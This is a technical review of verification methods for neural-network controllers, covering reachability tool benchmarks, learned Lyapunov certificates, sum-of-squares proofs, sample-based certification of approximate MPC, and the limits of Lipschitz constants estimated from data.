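*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison in which four tools ran on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach, from developers of α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant and splits the starting set when necessary. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, computes intervals or polytopes and treats the controller slightly differently.

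The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof covering the full starting set.

| Plant | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | no proof | 67 | 825 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
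| The same robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The size of the starting set matters more to the difficulty of verification than the number of state variables, which is a poor predictor. For the quadrotor, six of the twelve state variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach found a proof only when those six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume (own calculation).

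For the pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds over a 10-second task, so it takes 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent steps make the enclosures too large. CORA proved the property with every side of the starting box shortened to 40 per cent of its original length, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume (own calculation).

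In the docking task, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying this to the non-linear specification, but CORA's developers report that the reachable set explodes over time. The starting set may also be a cause (own calculation), because its fastest and closest state has a speed of 0.396 metres per second under a limit of 0.403. An enclosure that is 2 per cent too large therefore fails. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting velocities, which roughly halves that top speed.

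The way a controller is trained also affects how easily it can be verified. In the obstacle task, two networks each had two hidden layers of 64 units, but one was trained on individual states and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the network trained on sets about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

The tools can also show that a system violates its specification. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each did so within seven seconds for a twelve-state aircraft model. A simulated run with rounding errors would not strictly prove the violation, so CORA and JuliaReach compute an enclosure around the violating run.

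Immrax treats the network's command as updating continuously, whereas the other tools treat it as constant between samples. Because of this difference, the other three tools prove that the inverted pendulum's angle falls below 1 radian within half a second, but immrax finds a starting state from which it doesn't. A proof therefore applies only to the sampling period used in the model. For the rigid body, the published results for immrax contradict each other, with a refutation in the table and a proof in the text.

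All the networks in the comparison have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The set of solved tasks hardly changed from 2025, although a rewrite of JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, so the remaining difficulty is mainly the repeated interaction between network and plant.

A reachability proof normally covers only a fixed period. If the enclosure at some later sample fits inside the starting set, the same argument applies again, so the proof holds for all time (own remark).

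### Training a controller together with its certificate

A Lyapunov function can establish stability for all time without computing any trajectories. Linear MPC provides one, but a nonlinear plant with a learned controller usually does not. Researchers therefore train a second network alongside the controller to serve as the Lyapunov function V.

One common procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts both networks until V is positive and decreases at all training states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where one of these conditions fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and continues. If it proves that none exists, V is a valid certificate. Schwan and colleagues point out that each round can take a lot of computation and that the procedure is not guaranteed to finish.

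A barrier function is a similar certificate for safety. It is non-negative on the starting states and negative on the unsafe ones, and the closed loop never moves from a state where the function is non-negative to one where it is negative. A learner and a verifier can search for a barrier function in the same way (own remark).

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds slope limits into both networks. The plants run in continuous time with a disturbance of known maximum size, such as wind or friction, and the Lyapunov function V must decrease under the worst permitted disturbance. Training starts from a linear controller and penalises sampled states where V is not positive or does not decrease fast enough. Two more penalties enlarge the certified region by making V large and nearly constant on the edge of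 the state set. A separate verifier then checks the trained networks.

The slope limit barely restricts the Lyapunov function V, since multiplying V by a positive constant gives another Lyapunov function. The controller can't be rescaled freely, because it must be steep enough to stabilize the system. For an inverted pendulum, gravity alone requires a slope of 9.81 near the upright position (own calculation). Wei and colleagues allow slopes of up to 38 for the pendulum and 84 for a pole on a cart, choosing these limits to match or slightly exceed the gain of the linear controller.

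### From sample points to a whole region

Let Φ(x) be the margin by which the decrease condition holds at the state x. Checking Φ at finitely many samples proves nothing about the states between them unless something limits how fast Φ changes. If K is at least the Lipschitz constant of Φ, and every state is within a distance r of some sample, then

Φ(sample) > K · r at every sample

implies that Φ is positive everywhere.

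In the one-state example, v = x² decreases by ¾x² per step, and on |x| ≤ 2 this margin has slope at most 3. The margin is zero at the origin, so no sample spacing is fine enough there, and the check has to leave out a small interval around it. If that interval is |x| < 0.1, one slope bound for the whole range requires about 720 evenly spaced samples. With a separate bound for each cell, the cells can double in width with distance from the origin, and eight samples are enough (own calculation). Wei and colleagues also leave out a ball around the target, with a radius between 0.05 and 0.5, so they prove ultimate boundedness rather than convergence to the target.

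In continuous time, a Lipschitz constant for V is not enough. The rate at which V changes is its gradient times the plant's velocity, so the constant K of the margin contains, among other terms,

H · C + γ · (Cₓ + Cᵤ · γ_π).

Here γ and γ_π are the slope limits of V and the controller, H bounds the curvature of V, C is the plant's top speed, and Cₓ and Cᵤ are the plant's Lipschitz constants. A ReLU network has no curvature bound at its kinks, so V uses the smooth activation function tanh. The controller can still be a ReLU network, because K depends on the controller's slope but not its curvature. For the pendulum, the controller's slope alone contributes 38 to K, so a margin of 0.1 at a sample covers only states within 0.0026 of that sample (own calculation).

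The verifier of Wei and colleagues refines the grid only where necessary. It starts with the whole state set as one box, computes a lower bound on the margin from the box's midpoint, and halves the box if this bound is negative. It tightens the bound by also using derivatives at the midpoint. The limits on each layer's slope yield formulas that bound the second and third derivatives of V, and these bounds account for the omitted higher-order terms.

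The worst-case number of boxes needed to check a function of n states to within a tolerance δ grows as (K/δ)ⁿ with a slope bound K and as (H/δ)^(n/2) with a curvature bound H. The curvature bound halves the exponent, as it does for the number of affine pieces. For four states, a cube of side 1, K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, the theorems give about 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes with the slope bound and 1.6 × 10⁷ with the curvature bound (own calculation).

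The measured times show the same contrast. On the pendulum, proving the decrease took 0.17 seconds with slope bounds alone and 0.71 seconds with derivatives. On the pole on a cart, which has four states, the proof with slope bounds alone had not finished after four hours, while the one with derivatives took 13 seconds.

### What the learned certificates cover

The table gives the share of the state set that Wei and colleagues certify, the share for the linear controller, and the time one graphics processor takes to prove that V decreases. The ranges cover V with one to three hidden layers of 128 units. For the last two plants, V has one hidden layer and no shares are published.

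| Plant | States | Certified share | Linear controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 72–75% | 23% | 0.6–0.7 s |
| Vehicle following a circle | 2 | 62–64% | 51% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 40–42% | 0.12% | 1.3–1.7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 5.4% | 0.19% | 13–78 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | – | – | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | – | 9.5 h |

The certified share falls partly because an ellipsoid fills less of a box as the number of states grows. The largest ellipsoid that fits takes up 79 per cent of the box with two states, 31 per cent with four and 1.6 per cent with eight (own calculation). The pendulum's region is therefore about as large as an ellipse could be, while the cart's 5.4 per cent is well below what an ellipsoid could fill.

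Running time is a more serious limit. Going from four states to eight multiplies it by about 2,600 when V has one hidden layer, and Wei and colleagues expect larger systems to become intractable. The solver dReal, which earlier work on Lyapunov functions often used, did not finish proving that V decreases for the cart within four hours. α,β-CROWN proved the decrease for the pendulum in 4 to 9 seconds but returned invalid numbers or an error for most other plants.

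The method leaves a gap in how it chooses the certified region (own reading). This region consists of the states in the state set where V is below a certain level, and trajectories cannot leave it if V exceeds that level on the whole edge of the state set. Wei and colleagues take the level from samples on the edge, but none of their three checks covers the points between these samples. Because the slope of V is limited, lowering the level slightly would close the gap. For the pendulum, with samples every 0.01 along the edge, the level would need to drop by only 0.005 from 1.19. With eight states, the edge is seven-dimensional and would need too many samples, so the box-splitting verifier would have to check it instead.

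The other gap is that the verifier also reports success once it has determined the smallest margin to within 10⁻⁶, even if that margin might be slightly negative. For the cart, the quadrotor and the arm, the required decrease at the edge of the excluded ball is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so a successful run would prove that V decreases there only if it ended with a non-negative lower bound on the margin.

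### Algebraic certificates

One can also describe the closed loop by polynomial equations and inequalities and derive the decrease of the Lyapunov function from them, without dividing the state space into boxes. A simple description of a ReLU unit with input z and output y requires only that y lie between 0 and z, which is equivalent to y(z − y) ≥ 0. This sector constraint is one of several kinds of quadratic constraint. Others limit the slope of a unit between two inputs or relate its values at different times.

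For example, let the plant be x⁺ = −0.8x + u with u = max(0, x), and let v = x² (own example). The decrease is

x² − (u − 0.8x)² = 0.36x² + 1.6xu − u².

The sector constraint gives xu ≥ u², so the right-hand side is at least 0.36x² + 0.6u², which is positive except at the origin. We don't need to consider the two cases of the ReLU separately, and the proof holds for every activation function between 0 and x.

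This generality can also make a proof impossible. The plant x⁺ = −1.5x + 2u with the same controller is stable. A state of −1 moves to 1.5 and then halves at every step. But the sector constraint also allows u = 0 at every step, which makes the state grow without limit, so stability cannot be proved from that constraint alone (own example).

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, describe each ReLU unit exactly, with

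y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

These three conditions define the graph of the unit exactly, so the graph is a semialgebraic set, meaning a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. The method also lets V depend on the network's output. In the example, V = x² + 2(u − x)² is 3 at the state −1, then 2.25 and 0.5625 at the next two states, and it decreases from every state except the origin (own example). The polynomial description must contain the network twice, once for each of the two successive states at which V is compared.

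The proof then requires writing the decrease as a sum of squares plus terms that the constraints make non-negative or zero. Finding such a formula means solving a semidefinite program, whose size depends on the number of units and the degree of the polynomials. For a network with 24 units, two states and one command, the description has 54 variables. The largest matrix has 55 rows for polynomials of degree two and 1,540 for degree four (own calculation).

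Detailleur and colleagues look for a large region of attraction, the set of states from which the loop converges to the target. They start with a tiny region around the target, obtained from a linear approximation of the loop, and require that no step of the loop leaves the region, which is a barrier condition. The unknown region and the unknown multipliers in the proof are multiplied together, so a single convex program cannot find both. The method therefore holds one fixed while improving the other, then swaps them. Every round gives a valid certificate and the region never shrinks, but the method may stop before it finds the largest region such a certificate could cover.

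The plant must be polynomial, so the sine in the pendulum's equation must be replaced by a polynomial and the proof must account for the error (own remark). The usual tanh function has no exact polynomial description either, so Detailleur and colleagues propose similarly shaped functions that have one. They also note that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a loop with a single unit, so probably no efficient method can verify every stable loop.

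### What each method requires

| Method | Model of the plant | Smoothness constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound over time | constants only | Lipschitz constants of plant and controller |
| Reachability with zonotopes or Taylor models | explicit equations | none; the tool computes bounds from the equations |
| Grid check in continuous time | equations or bounds on them | Lipschitz constants of plant, controller and V, and a curvature bound for V |
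| Box splitting with derivatives | equations with two continuous derivatives | also bounds on third derivatives of V and second derivatives of the plant |
| Quadratic constraints | explicit equations | the range of slopes of each activation function, known in advance |
| Semialgebraic sets | polynomial equations | none for ReLU networks |

When the explicit equations are only a model of the real machine, Wei and colleagues treat the difference between the two as a disturbance. If this difference is zero at the target and has Lipschitz constants Eₓ in the state and Eᵤ in the command, the disturbance at state x is at most (Eₓ + Eᵤγ_π)‖x‖. With the cart's slope limit of γ_π = 84, an error of 0.01 in the effect of each unit of force adds 0.84‖x‖ to this bound (own calculation). A steep controller therefore needs a very accurate model, and if Eₓ or Eᵤ is set too low, the verifier can certify a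 loop that is unstable on the real machine.

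## Lipschitz constants estimated from data

The mixed-integer programs that compute a small network's largest error exactly do not work for nonlinear MPC. A designer can still compare the solver's commands with the network's at many states, but needs a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the states in between, as with sampled checks of a Lyapunov function. For a nonlinear controller, this constant is often hard to derive from the equations, so designers tend to estimate it from samples too. If the constant is too small, the guarantee may be false.

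### From errors at samples to a bound everywhere

Suppose the feedback law has slope at most K, the network has slope at most K′, and the two differ by at most e at every sample. If a state x is a distance r from its nearest sample, the law changes by at most Kr between the two and the network by at most K′r. Therefore

‖u_nn(x) − u(x)‖ ≤ e + (K + K′) · r.

To keep the error below ε everywhere, every state must lie within (ε − e)/(K + K′) of a sample. This distance is the coverage radius.

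If the slopes sum to 10 and the error margin is 0.05, the radius is 0.005. In the largest-coordinate norm, each sample then covers a cube of side 0.01, so covering a unit cube of n states takes 100ⁿ samples. This is 10⁴ samples for two states, 10⁸ for four and 10¹² for six (own calculation). In the Euclidean norm, four states need sixteen times as many samples, because the corners of a four-dimensional cube are twice as far from its centre as its faces, which halves the side of the cube each sample covers.

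Adding the two slopes gives a pessimistic bound, since it allows for the law rising where the network falls. A well-trained network mostly rises and falls with the law, so the slope of their difference can be far smaller than the sum. But bounding that slope requires knowing the law's derivative between samples.

### A certificate for nonlinear MPC

Schwan and colleagues designed a tube controller that tolerates a known command error, then used a mixed-integer program to show that the network's error was smaller than that. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces the mixed-integer program with samples and slope bounds, so that the scheme works for nonlinear plants.

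The designer chooses the permitted error ε. This error shifts the next state by at most Kᵤε, where Kᵤ is the plant's Lipschitz constant for changes in the command, and the MPC controller treats the shift as a disturbance. It plans with command limits tightened by ε and with state limits that tighten further at each predicted step, because an early shift can grow by a factor of Kₓ per step. With any network that stays within ε of this controller, a valid plan still exists at every step, and the state settles into a region around the target whose size depends on the disturbance.

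A nonlinear MPC law may be discontinuous, for instance where the solver switches between local optima. The 2024 version of the certificate assumed a Lipschitz constant for the whole state set, but the new version requires only local regularity. At each state the closed loop visits, the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, each active constraint must have a positive multiplier, and the cost must curve upwards in the directions the constraints leave open. The command is then a differentiable function of the state in some neighbourhood where the same constraints stay active. The error bound holds at a state if some sample lies both within the coverage radius and in this neighbourhood.

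As Alsmeier and colleagues point out, dense samples alone do not ensure the second part, because the nearest sample to a state may lie just outside the state's neighbourhood. This is harmless if the law is continuous at the edge, since the slope bound then applies on each side in turn (own remark). If the law jumps there, halving the coverage radius fixes most cases. If the state lies in a ball of half the original coverage radius that fits inside its neighbourhood, the finer cover puts a sample in that ball, and every point of the ball is within the original coverage radius of the state. With four state variables this takes sixteen times as many samples, and it still fails in sharp corners of a neighbourhood (own proof).

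The regularity conditions fail at some states, typically on the boundaries where the set of active limits changes. The closed-loop theorem assumes that the set of these states has zero volume and that a random disturbance with a continuous distribution acts on the plant. The plant then has zero probability of reaching one of them, so the guarantee holds with probability 1.

### The reactor example

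The test plant is a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The command is the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50, and the controller updates it every half minute. Alsmeier and colleagues permit an error of 0.05, a tenth of the command range, and add a disturbance of 0.001. By the last step of the ten-step plan, the tightening reduces the width of each concentration's permitted range from 0.40 to about 0.30 (own calculation).

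They built the controller in this order:

1. They evaluated a grid of 21⁴ = 194,481 states and kept the 60,626 from which the robust controller can continue indefinitely, according to a numerical check.
2. They estimated the law's slope at 10,000 points of this set from finite differences, which compare the commands at two states a tiny step apart. The result was 3.1531.
3. They fixed a slope limit of 3.5 for the network and enforced it by shrinking the weight matrices after every training step.
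4. With 0.01 set aside for errors at the samples, the coverage radius came to 0.04/6.6531 = 0.0060122.
5. They ran the MPC solver at 6,417,883 grid states and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on the results.

At the reported average solving time, step 5 takes about 37 hours on a single processor thread (own calculation). The trained network is within 0.00138 of the law at every sample. In simulations of 160 steps from each of 100 new starting states, its largest error was 0.00086 and no limit was violated. The network computes a command in 0.59 milliseconds on average, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the solver.

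The observed error is 58 times smaller than the certified one, so the network looks excellent. The certificate depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant of 3.1531, which is the largest of 10,000 local slopes, with no safety factor added. If the sample points were random, there would be a 5 per cent chance that they all missed a steep region filling 0.03 per cent of the set. In four dimensions, that region could be a cube 13 per cent as wide as the set (own calculation).

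Training achieved an error of 0.00138 rather than the planned 0.01, so the bound of 0.05 holds for any law with slope up to 4.59. The training data also give better evidence about the slope than the finite differences do. The network's slope is provably at most 3.5, and the network matches the law to within 0.00138 at all 6.4 million grid states. The law's average slope between neighbouring grid states, which are about 0.006 apart, is therefore at most 3.96. The certificate could fail only if the law had a steep feature narrow enough to fit between grid points (own calculation).

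The edge of the set is another weak point. Alsmeier and colleagues laid the grid over a box and discarded the points outside the set, so the grid point nearest to a state just inside the edge may have been discarded (own remark). The set and the plant's two Lipschitz constants, 1.11 and 0.05, are also numerical estimates.

In the second example, a drone moving vertically, the plant's Lipschitz constants can be read off the equations. The paper uses 1.05 for changes in the state, but the Euclidean value is 1.025. The error is conservative, but over a horizon of 30 steps it raises the tightening at the last step from 6.4 to 9.4, in a state set 60 metres high (own calculation). The drone's control law is much steeper than the first example's, with an estimated slope of 19.9. The certificate took 1.2 million samples for two states, even with a permitted error of 3 newtons in a range of ±30.

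### The steepest observed slope is a lower bound

The largest slope between any two samples in a data set is, by definition, at most the true Lipschitz constant, and it is usually below it. Data alone cannot give an upper bound, because adding a bump that is zero at every sample leaves the data unchanged and can make the function as steep as one likes (own argument).

A narrow peak shows how easily this can happen (own example). Suppose a law on the unit cube of four states has slope 1, except for a peak of height 0.1 that fills a cube of side 0.05 and has slope 4. The peak takes up 0.05⁴, or about six millionths, of the volume. The probability that 100,000 uniform random samples all miss it is

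(1 − 0.05⁴)^100,000 ≈ 0.54.

Even if a sample lands on the peak, the estimate may be too low. For example, if one sample lands halfway up and the nearest sample outside the peak is 0.025 away, the slope between them is 2, half the true value. Reducing the probability of missing the peak altogether to 1 per cent takes about 740,000 samples.

Measurement noise can instead raise the estimate, since two nearby samples with opposite errors can suggest a slope that does not exist. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) removes this effect when the noise is bounded. It subtracts twice the bound on the output noise from the difference in outputs and adds twice the bound on the input noise to the distance between inputs, which again gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The paper also proves that with enough data the estimate is probably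 approximately correct, in the sense of learning theory. Such results normally limit the share of randomly drawn pairs whose slope exceeds the estimate, and a narrow peak adds almost nothing to that share (own remark).

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) covers simulations with normally distributed noise. Keslin accepts that data can't yield an upper bound unless they include every point, and instead constructs a lower confidence bound, the smallest Lipschitz constant a function can have and still fit the noisy averages. This bound converges to the true constant as the samples fill the space. Keslin suggests lowering the confidence level until the bound overestimates the constant with high probability. But any overestimate then comes from fitting the noise more closely, so it doesn't depend on how steep the function is at unsampled points (own remark).

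### What the remedies assume

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, is the most common way to get beyond the observed maximum. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which calls the Lipschitz constant critical prior knowledge for its method, recommends this procedure:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of samples and record the steepest slope.
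2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the recorded maxima.
4. Take the fitted upper end as the Lipschitz constant.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) adds a margin to its fitted estimate of the Lipschitz constant so that the result exceeds the true constant with a probability the user chooses. A higher probability makes the margin larger and the robot's plans more cautious.

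The theorem behind the fit applies only if the maxima have a limiting distribution, a condition that *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) states. In practice, the steepest slopes must also continue the pattern of those already seen. With the narrow peak, 50 batches of 1,000 pairs use 100,000 states, and the probability that none of these states lies in the peak is 0.54. The maxima then cluster near 1, the fit looks good, and the chosen confidence level is meaningless. The condition can also fail harmlessly. For the saturated one-state law, any pair of states in the middle strip gives a slope of exactly 1/2, so nearly every batch has the same maximum. There is then no variation to fit, but the estimate is already correct (own examples).

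*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) estimates the full distribution of slopes by smoothing those observed in archived plant data. It criticises older estimators for not certifying the quality of their estimates, and states conditions under which its own estimate is right with high probability. Archived data come from normal operation, so they may contain little information about the unusual states a new controller could bring about (own remark).

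*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates the Lipschitz constant by rounding the largest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed list, such as the powers of two. With uniform random samples, the estimate becomes a valid upper bound after finitely many evaluations. A coarser list makes the estimate valid sooner but overshoots the true constant by more. The number of evaluations needed depends on the function, so a user can't tell from the data whether the estimate is valid yet.

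Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of 1.1 assumes that no hidden slope is more than 10 per cent above the observed maximum. The narrow peak would need a factor of 4. A safety factor increases the number of samples moderately when the network's slope makes up much of the sum. In the reactor example, doubling the law's slope bound would multiply the number of samples by 4.7, to about 30 million (own calculation).

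A Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to hold between the samples only if it is derived from equations. For linear MPC, the largest gain over all critical regions is the exact constant. For a nonlinear plant, one can bound the derivatives of its equations over the whole state set. A bound on curvature would also help, since it would limit how quickly the slope can grow away from a sample, but that bound must also hold at unsampled states and so needs its own justification.

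### Plants whose equations are unknown

The same bound appears when the function behind the data is the plant. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train one network to predict how fast the state changes, then use this model to train a controller and a Lyapunov function V. The solver dReal checks that V decreases at a rate of at least β under the model, outside a small region around the target. If the slope of V is at most M, V also decreases on the real plant provided that

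M · (e + (K + K′) · r) < β,

where K is now the Lipschitz constant of the plant, K′ that of the model, e the model's largest error at the samples, and r the coverage radius over states and commands together.

The method assumes that K and a linear approximation of the plant around the target are known. In the experiments, K comes from the true equations. For an inverted pendulum it is 33.214, which equals the length of the gradient of the pendulum's equation (own calculation). For a plant whose equations are unknown, K would have to come from physical reasoning or from one of the estimates above.

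Both proofs hold by only a small margin. For the pendulum, the left-hand side is 0.0196 and β is 0.02, and the proof fails if K exceeds 50.5. For a vehicle following a path, Zhou and colleagues bound K by 45, and the proof fails if K exceeds 47.7 (own calculation).

The pendulum's coverage radius of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is a bigger problem. Covering all the states and torques considered would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples. Sampling only the torques that the controller would choose would still take more than six billion. Zhou and colleagues used nine million samples for a simpler two-state example, enough to cover its square region of states to within 0.0006 at best (own calculation). They don't report the number of samples for the pendulum, and the radius looks unachievable.

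Most of this demand comes from the model, whose slope bound is 634, compared with 33 for the plant. Zhou and colleagues prove that some network can match the plant closely with a slope only slightly above the plant's. If training limited the model's slope to 35, the radius could be ten times larger and the number of samples a thousand times smaller (own calculation). Zhou and colleagues also list as limitations that the data are free of noise, the plants have few states, and the search may end without finding a Lyapunov function.

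### The dispute over norm bounds in safe learning

Engineers often tune a controller's parameters on the real machine, where a bad setting can cause damage. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries settings one at a time and aims never to test one whose performance falls below a threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each setting's performance with an uncertainty band. It tests a setting only if the whole band lies above the threshold.

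The width of a valid band depends on an assumed upper bound on the performance function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how large and irregular a function is, relative to a kernel that sets how closely the values at neighbouring points are related. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can derive such a bound from what engineers know about a machine. There are many formulas for the norm, but those that can be evaluated numerically give lower bounds. The implementations that Fiedler and colleagues know of avoid the problem by fixing the band's width, for example at two standard deviations, which voids the guarantee.

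They tested the consequences on 100 random functions whose norm was exactly 10, with 10,000 runs each.

| How the algorithm decides what is safe | Runs with an unsafe test | The same for the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band of two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
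| Norm bound 20 (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |
| Slope bound only | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

The algorithm was set to allow unsafe tests in at most 1 per cent of runs. With the norm bound of 2.5 it meets this limit on average, but the guarantee should hold for each function separately. A very large bound doesn't work either, because it makes the band so wide that no new setting looks safe.

The last row is their own algorithm, LoSBO. After a test with result y, it considers a setting at distance d safe if y − E − Kd is above the threshold, where E bounds the noise and K bounds the slope. If both bounds are correct, every test is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter version for control engineers, suggests taking K from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. It rules out estimating K on the machine, because the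 tests needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

Others keep the norm and estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data gathered during optimisation, assuming only that the function belongs to the right space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm of this kind and argues, in response to Fiedler and colleagues, that a Lipschitz constant is just as unknown as a norm and about as hard to estimate.

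The reply is right about estimation, but bounding the slope assumes less than bounding the norm. For the kernel in these experiments, a norm of at most 10 implies a slope of at most 71. The converse fails, because a function with a single kink has a finite slope but no finite norm (own calculation). An engineer can at least relate the slope bound to how sensitive the machine is. But the table doesn't show what happens when that bound is wrong, because Fiedler and colleagues set it by computing the slope of each test function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. Nobody can do this for an unknown function.

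The dispute also matters for learned controllers. Alsmeier and colleagues mention a method that replaces the network with kernel interpolation and uses a known bound on the norm of the MPC law to certify the interpolation error. The method cannot use very smooth kernels when the law has kinks, as linear MPC laws do (own remark).

### Statistical validation without a slope bound

One can also give up the claim about every state. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, a 2018 method by Hertneck and co-workers validates a learned MPC controller with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. If N independent random tests succeed with frequency p, then with confidence 1 − η the true probability of success is at least

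p − √(ln(1/η)/(2N)).

If every test succeeds, showing with 99 per cent confidence that the success probability is at least 99 per cent takes about 23,000 tests by this formula, or 459 by the exact calculation (own calculation). By comparison, the coverage certificate for the reactor took 6.4 million samples. Neither test count depends on the dimension of the state or on any slope.

The confidence level means that a controller that falls short of the claimed success probability would pass at most one test series in a hundred. The success probability applies to a new test from the same distribution as the old ones. The narrow peak is consistent with a claim about 99 per cent of the states because it fills only six millionths of the volume. But a coverage certificate that relies on an underestimated slope may be false.

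However, trajectories may pass through the exceptions, as with the sampled cost bound of Wang and colleagues. Simulating whole trajectories from random starting states, as Karg and Lucia do, avoids this problem if a test succeeds only when the error stays within its limit at every step. The resulting probability also depends on the disturbances in the simulation. In the reactor example, 92 of the 100 starting states were random, and Alsmeier and colleagues placed the other eight near the extremes of the set. With no failures among the 92, at most 3.2 per cent of random starts would lead to a violation within the 160 simulated steps, at 95 per cent confidence (own calculation).

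If validation fails, the 2018 method adds training data and tries again. Each attempt needs fresh test states and could pass a bad controller by luck. At 99 per cent confidence per attempt, the chance of this happening at least once in ten attempts is up to 10 per cent (own calculation).

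## Feedback laws that have no Lipschitz constant

The size theorems and the sample-based certificates assume that a good feedback law with bounded slope exists. Ferlez and colleagues make this assumption partly to exclude tasks that no continuous controller can achieve. For other tasks, a continuous law would work, but the law the designer wants a network to imitate jumps from one command to another.

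### What a jump does to the approximation error

Suppose the law's command jumps by J across some boundary in the state space. Two states on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close, so a continuous network gives them almost the same command. The law's commands there differ by J, so the network's error is at least about J/2 at one of them. Every ReLU network is continuous, so adding pieces, layers or units cannot bring the largest error below J/2 (own proof).

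A network can still confine the large errors to a narrow strip along the boundary. Switching commands within a width w takes a slope of about J/w, which is 200 for J = 2 and w = 0.01. With that slope, a sensor error of 0.001 can change the command by 0.2. At a fixed command error, the lattice theorem's count for two states would be 40,000 times as large as for a slope of 1 (own calculation). The network may need very few units, since two ReLU units make the whole ramp if the boundary is straight.

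### Minimum-time control

Suppose a cart's acceleration equals the command u, which lies between −1 and 1, and the cart must come to rest at a target as fast as possible. The textbook solution is to push towards the target with full force and then brake with full force. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so the cart must start braking when it is that far from the target. The states where braking starts form the switching curve, across which the command jumps between 1 and −1. A continuous network cannot reproduce this jump, so its largest error is at least 1, which is the largest error of a network that always outputs zero.

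Continuous laws can nevertheless control this cart well. The table compares three laws when the cart starts from rest at distance 1 from the target (own calculations). Here x₁ is the position relative to the target and x₂ is the speed.

| Law | Slope | Time until the cart stays within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | none | 1.9 s |
| −(4x₁ + 4x₂), clipped to ±1 | 5.7 | 3.6 s |
| −(x₁ + 2x₂) | 2.2 | 6.6 s |

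Li and You's double integrator is a sampled version of the same plant, but their MPC law, which minimizes a quadratic cost, has a slope of only 1.412. The jump comes from minimizing time.

A Lipschitz law that updates the command continuously cannot bring the system from another state to the target in finite time. Only one trajectory passes through each state, both forwards and backwards in time, and the one through the target is the trajectory that rests there (own proof). Holding the command constant between samples removes this restriction. A linear law can then stop the cart exactly at the target in two samples, if the force limits allow it.

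### Left or right of an obstacle

For some tasks, every continuous feedback law fails. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat on the far side of a wall. At some position the dog's decision must switch from going left to going right. By a theorem of Milnor's, the set of states that converge to a stable target under a locally Lipschitz law must have the same shape as the whole space, up to smooth deformation. A plane with a rectangle cut out for the wall has a hole, so no such law can make the cat's position a stable target that the dog reaches from every starting position.

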